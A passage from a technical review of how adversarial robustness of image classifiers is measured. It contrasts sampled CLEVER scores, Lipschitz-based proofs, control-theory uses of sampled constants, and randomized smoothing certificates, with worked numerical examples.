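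*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a standard evaluation can miss. The defence combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy versions of the image. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes. Attacks that averaged over the randomness and replaced the combining step with a simple mean cut the accuracy to 11%.

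They also applied a unit test to the original evaluation. The test retrains the last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack. The original attack found one for only 60% of inputs, so it was too weak. CLEVER could be tested similarly by retraining a network's last layer so that each image has an adversarial example at a known distance, and checking that the scores are smaller than that distance. No such test seems to have been published.

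Some recent checks examine the gradients directly. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied a defence based on image compression and replaced the gradient of one compression model with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient had been useless to the attack. *DRIFT* (2025) compared BPDA gradients with slopes measured from the network's outputs, using ten random directions per image and distances from 0.0001 to 0.01. The two mostly agreed to within 0.01, and the paper concludes that the defence doesn't mask gradients.

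The comparison with measured slopes is probably the most useful of these checks for CLEVER, because it tests the size of the gradient. Over many stairs, the mixed staircase has about the same slope as the original network, so the measured slopes would be about five times those from backpropagation. Each measurement takes only two runs of the network. The check still depends on random points and directions, though, so it would miss the cliff in the one-neuron network.

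The 2018 warning signs are still in use. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector does not mask gradients, because adversarial examples made for other models had almost no effect on it while direct attacks were strong. It leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. Comparing transferred and direct attacks may be unreliable for networks with rounded values, since a masked network can pass this test if adversarial examples transfer poorly to it. Bernhard and colleagues found that they transferred very poorly between full-precision and rounded networks, whereas *Securing LLMs in the Wild* describes transfer as often more successful against rounded ones.

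Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, combines many attacks with an automatic screen for gradient masking, and reports that the screen was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure reflects false alarms but not the masked networks that the screen missed, which could have falsely high CLEVER scores. Talluri also concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised and multimodal models.

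## Use in practice: estimates, probabilistic guarantees and certificates

Developers can compute a CLEVER score with a single function call in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library from IBM Research. The library has separate functions for the targeted and untargeted scores. Both follow the original algorithm, which does not check for gradient masking or for steep regions that the samples missed, so users depend on the documentation to know what the score means.

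### How a toolkit and a survey describe the score

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, write that CLEVER "estimates" a lower bound γ on the perturbation needed to change the answer for an input x. They explain that every input closer to x than γ gets the same answer. This explanation is a stronger claim than "estimates", because it defines a certificate, whereas an estimate of a safe distance can have an error of unknown size and direction. They cite a corollary in the CLEVER paper, which is correct but divides the margin by the true Lipschitz constant, while the library divides by an estimate of that constant, the fitted endpoint. The explanation did not hold for the one-hidden-layer CIFAR-10 network in the original experiments, whose average score for the runner-up class was 2.3 times the average attack distortion.

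Nicolae and colleagues justify the estimate by saying that the Lipschitz constant generally has no closed-form expression or upper bound. They are right about the closed form, but upper bounds such as Fast-Lip's do exist, and readers of the documentation could wrongly conclude that sampling is the only option.

The library lists CLEVER as one of four robustness metrics, which measure very different things. One is a verification method for decision-tree ensembles. Another, empirical robustness, is the average size of the perturbations with which an attack changed the model's answer, leaving out inputs on which the attack failed. It divides each perturbation's size by the norm of the input, whereas the CLEVER score is an absolute distance. For an image of ℓ2 norm 10, a distortion of 0.5 is reported as 0.05, so a user who compared it directly with a valid CLEVER score of 0.3 would wrongly think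 that the score was too high. The fourth metric, loss sensitivity, is supposed to estimate a Lipschitz constant, which depends on the maximum gradient norm, but it averages the gradient norm over the test inputs.

Surveys are more careful. Luo and colleagues give extreme value theory its own section among six groups of methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. They write that approaches such as CLEVER scale well and often produce tight estimates, "yet they do not provide formal certificates". That is accurate, and it means the score can be used for exploration but not to support a safety claim. The word "tight" is more doubtful, because it normally describes a bound close to the true value, and CLEVER's estimates were on average 37% too low on one set of small networks and 28% too high on another. The review also discusses CLEVER under the heading "Certifiable Robustness via Local Lipschitz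 Bound", which would mislead someone who read only the headings, though Luo and colleagues again state there that it does not yield a certificate.

Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), reprints this review as its literature chapter, so the two count as one opinion. Jordan and Dimakis use the plainer word "heuristic", which implies no guarantee for any single input.

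### Sampled constants in control

Control engineers make the same substitution. Many of their safety theorems assume that a system's Lipschitz constant is at most some number L, but applications often estimate L from samples. The safe exploration method of Yang and colleagues illustrates the appeal and the risk of doing this.

The method lets a learning system try only actions it can prove are safe. For each state and action, it keeps a set of possible next states. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L, so the next states from two starting points can differ by at most L times the distance between those points. After each observed transition, the method deletes the candidates for nearby starting points that violate this bound. If L is below the true constant, the method may delete the state the system will reach, which can make a dangerous action look safe. If L is too large, the method deletes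 too few candidates and exploration stops.

Yang and colleagues measured the downside of a large L on a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose speed the controller can change. Its dynamics are linear, so the true Lipschitz constant is known to be √3 (about 1.73).

| Value of L | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

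Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L by 15% made the method almost useless. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a large L and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, but never going below the true value. However, a smaller L always deletes at least as many candidates, so the zone that looks safe keeps growing as L falls, and there is no sign when L drops below the true constant. For systems with recorded data, they suggest the reverse Weibull fit, which can give a value above or below the true constant. Their experiments had no safety violations but used fixed values of L, so this result doesn't support the fitted estimate.

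In *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis*, Chang, Shakeri and Mesbahi (2026) plan a path for a vehicle that has only noisy measurements of its position. They also compute a funnel, a tube around the path that should always contain the vehicle despite disturbances. Their proposition guarantees this if, at every time step, the nonlinear part of the dynamics satisfies a Lipschitz bound γ and certain matrix inequalities hold.

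Their abstract describes funnels that "certify" bounds on the errors. However, they get γ by sampling points on the surface of a ball around each planned state, and they acknowledge that the proposition therefore "holds empirically, unless a global Lipschitz condition is used". They reject the global condition as generally too conservative. An empirical result supports the claim that the vehicle stayed in the tube in the simulations, but not the word "certify" in the abstract, which doesn't mention the limitation.

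In simulations of a unicycle model with three state variables, the jointly designed controller kept the vehicle within the bound, while a controller designed in separate steps did not. Sampling is far more reliable in three dimensions than in thousands, so γ may well have been accurate. However, the matrix inequalities were slightly violated, by up to 0.00135. A proven γ may even have been possible for this model, because its only nonlinear terms are the speed multiplied by the cosine and sine of the heading, and the slopes of these are easy to bound by hand once the speed has a limit.

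Chi and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly assume a Lipschitz constant in their optimality guarantee, though their search algorithm doesn't need it to choose its next point. When they search on an approximation fitted to samples, they also assume that the approximation is good at the points the guarantee concerns. They need this assumption because sampling can leave a few points where the approximation is poor, and the optimum could be one of them. Anyone using the guarantee still has to prove its assumptions.

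Others build networks so that the constant is known in advance. Luo and colleagues review several such designs, including one that rescales each layer's weight matrix during training so that the layer cannot stretch its input. If a whole network has Lipschitz constant 1 in ℓ2, an input with a margin of 3 has a certified radius of 3/√2, or about 2.1. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the predicted class's logit while raising a rival's. However, designers usually estimate a matrix's largest stretch factor by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If they stop too early, the rescaled layer can still stretch its input slightly, and the certificate needs a correction.

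Luo and colleagues also give a good example of combining proofs with numerical searches. Earlier papers had used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid function, which is a valid upper bound but a loose one. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is 1/4. As a check, they ran a gradient-based search for the steepest point of each activation function. Finding a point steeper than a claimed constant shows that the constant is too small, but failing to find one does not show that it is large enough, so they also needed the proof.

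### Three kinds of claim

A robustness radius can come with no statement of error, a bound on the probability of error, or a proof that rules out error.

A CLEVER score is a point estimate with no estimate of its error. A confidence interval for the fitted endpoint would provide one only if the reverse Weibull model were correct.

A high-probability guarantee is a statement such as "this radius is safe, and the procedure that produced it gives a false radius for at most one input in 1,000 on average". The statement is a guarantee only if the probability follows from the sampling procedure itself and not from an untested assumption about the network.

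Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, LipMIP and networks with a Lipschitz constant known from their design can all give deterministic certificates. These certificates fail mainly because of rounding in the software.

Papers use "exact" in different senses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for methods that propagate intervals or linear bounds through a network, as opposed to high-probability methods. Methods that are exact in this sense can still give radii far below the minimum distortion. Luo and colleagues call LipMIP exact because it computes the Lipschitz constant itself, though not the minimum distortion.

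### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a high-probability guarantee and, like CLEVER, works by sampling around an input. It builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. For an input x, the new classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value. This class is estimated by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of x.

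Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives this most likely class. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, recount the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer does not change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

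The reason is geometric. Moving the input by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the question is how far p can fall as a result. The worst case is a base classifier that gives the winning class on one side of a flat boundary and another class beyond it, with δ pointing straight at the boundary. The boundary is then σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and the move brings it closer by ‖δ‖. The new probability is

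Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

No other arrangement of the classes lowers p by more than this. The winning class keeps more than half of the probability as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the theorem's radius.

The radius in this formula is also a kind of margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as in the theorem behind CLEVER. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), and the constant is 1/σ because Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier is. CLEVER computes the margin exactly and estimates the constant by sampling, whereas randomized smoothing has a proven constant and uses sampling only for the margin.

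### A worked example

The probability p has no simple formula for a neural network, so the user estimates it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Putting the observed share of 1 into the formula would give an infinite radius, which is absurd.

The method instead uses a lower confidence bound on p, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It comes from the exact binomial distribution and does not rely on a large-sample approximation. If the true probability were p, the chance of 100,000 agreeing answers would be p^100,000. The user chooses an acceptable probability of failure, here 0.001, and finds the value of p at which the chance of such a result is exactly that:

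p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. The table also includes two cases in which some noisy copies get a different answer.

| Agreeing answers out of 100,000 | Radius from the observed share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.421 | 0.414 |
| 99,000 | 1.163 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 | infinite | 1.906 |

The confidence bound lowers the radius very little in the first two rows. It matters most when the sample contains no bad outcome, which is also when a CLEVER score is most likely to be far too high. Collecting more samples would increase the radius only slowly, from 1.9 to about 2.2 with a million agreeing answers.

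### Why sampling works for an average and not for a maximum

The figure 0.99993 comes from the same calculation as the bound on the share of a ball where the gradient norm exceeds the sampled maximum. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, the share of unseen bad cases is at most about 7 in 100,000. That bound is enough for the smoothed classifier, because its answer depends only on the probability of each class, and noise that the sample missed can change a probability only by as much as its share. The bound does not limit the maximum gradient norm, because a region that fills a billionth of the ball can contain a gradient of any size.

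The single-neuron network has a minimum distortion of 0.51 but a CLEVER score of 5. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.09 spreads its samples along u about as widely as CLEVER does. All 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly get the same answer, so this sample, like CLEVER's, would include no adversarial examples. But the certified radius would be 0.09 × 3.81, or 0.34, which is below 0.51. With σ = 0.5, about 15% of the noisy copies would land beyond the boundary, and the certified radius would be about 0.50, close to the true minimum distortion.

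The boundary in this example is flat, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answers as the original, but in general the two can differ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original may have an adversarial example well inside the certified radius. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which works well only if the original can classify noisy inputs correctly. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes the noisy inputs harder to classify.

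The deployed system also has to run the base classifier many times for each input. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set at 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card, or about 110 seconds per image. This is slow for use in a car, but it takes less computation than CLEVER, whose original settings need 512,000 gradients for each rival class.

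### What the probability refers to

In ordinary randomized smoothing, the failure probability of 0.001 is only over the random noise that the user draws. It applies to each input separately, including one chosen by an attacker. Across 50,000 images, one could expect up to 50 false radii.

Park and colleagues' own method, RRISE, makes certification much faster and changes what the probability means. They train a second network to predict p from the clean input in a single pass. Its predictions may be too high, so they test it on separate inputs to find a correction δ, which they subtract from every later prediction. With probability at least 1 − β − γ, the corrected value is no larger than the true p. Here β covers the sampling noise in the test and γ covers the second network's errors.

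On image benchmarks, the share of images that RRISE both classified correctly and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from ordinary sampling. RRISE used one pass in place of up to 10,000 evaluations. After roughly 100,000 inputs, this saves more computation than it took to prepare the second network.

RRISE's guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in the test. It holds on average over typical inputs, so some kinds of input could fail much more often than others. An attacker who searches for an input on which the second network is overconfident breaks the assumption. RRISE still gives a probabilistic guarantee, but it is narrower than the per-input guarantee of ordinary smoothing, even though both can be stated with the same percentage.

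### What a true certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers and users expect too much even from valid certificates. A certificate does not show that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. An adversarial example can itself be certified, in which case the model is guaranteed to give the same wrong answer throughout the certified ball.

Their illustration is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing certifies every input at a radius of about 0.34, yet on a test set with ten equally common classes the classifier is right only 10% of the time. Researchers avoid this problem in benchmarks by counting only inputs that the classifier gets right, but a deployed system can't do this because it doesn't know the correct labels.

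Certificates may also help attackers. If a system reveals that no change of answer is possible within a distance of 1.9, an attacker can start searching beyond that distance. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Their strongest conclusion is that users can rely only on the absence of a certificate. This is fair for an operator who receives inputs from strangers, but seems too strong for one who has good reason to trust the original input and wants to know whether small disturbances could change the answer.

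The ball is also small. An ℓ2 radius of 1.9, spread evenly, allows each value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 9 brightness levels out of 255, but each value in an ImageNet photograph by only about 1. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture usually changes its pixel values by far more than this, so the certificate doesn't cover such changes, although a person would see the same picture.

### Reading a reported radius

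Four questions separate these claims:

1. **What does the method bound?** Find the theorem behind the number and check where each term came from. If a theorem needs an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant and the constant came from samples, the result bounds nothing.
2. **In which direction?** Only a lower bound on the minimum distortion supports a claim of safety, so an attack distortion cannot.
3. **With what probability, and over what?** The chance of error may refer to the noise drawn for one input, to a population of inputs, or to a fitted model that may be wrong.
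4. **For which function?** The guarantee may apply to a smoothed classifier, to a version of the network without its preprocessing, or to exact arithmetic that the deployed program does not use. It also applies to one input and one norm.

| Reported number | What it bounds | Chance that the bound is false | Classifier it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER score | nothing (an estimate that can err either way) | unknown | the original, or a stand-in if the user applies BPDA |
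| Attack distortion | minimum distortion, from above | none | the original |
| Radius from a proven Lipschitz bound | minimum distortion, from below | none, apart from rounding | the original |
| Radius from randomized smoothing | minimum distortion, from below | chosen by the user, for each input | the smoothed classifier |
| Radius from RRISE | minimum distortion, from below | chosen by the user, averaged over typical inputs | the smoothed classifier |
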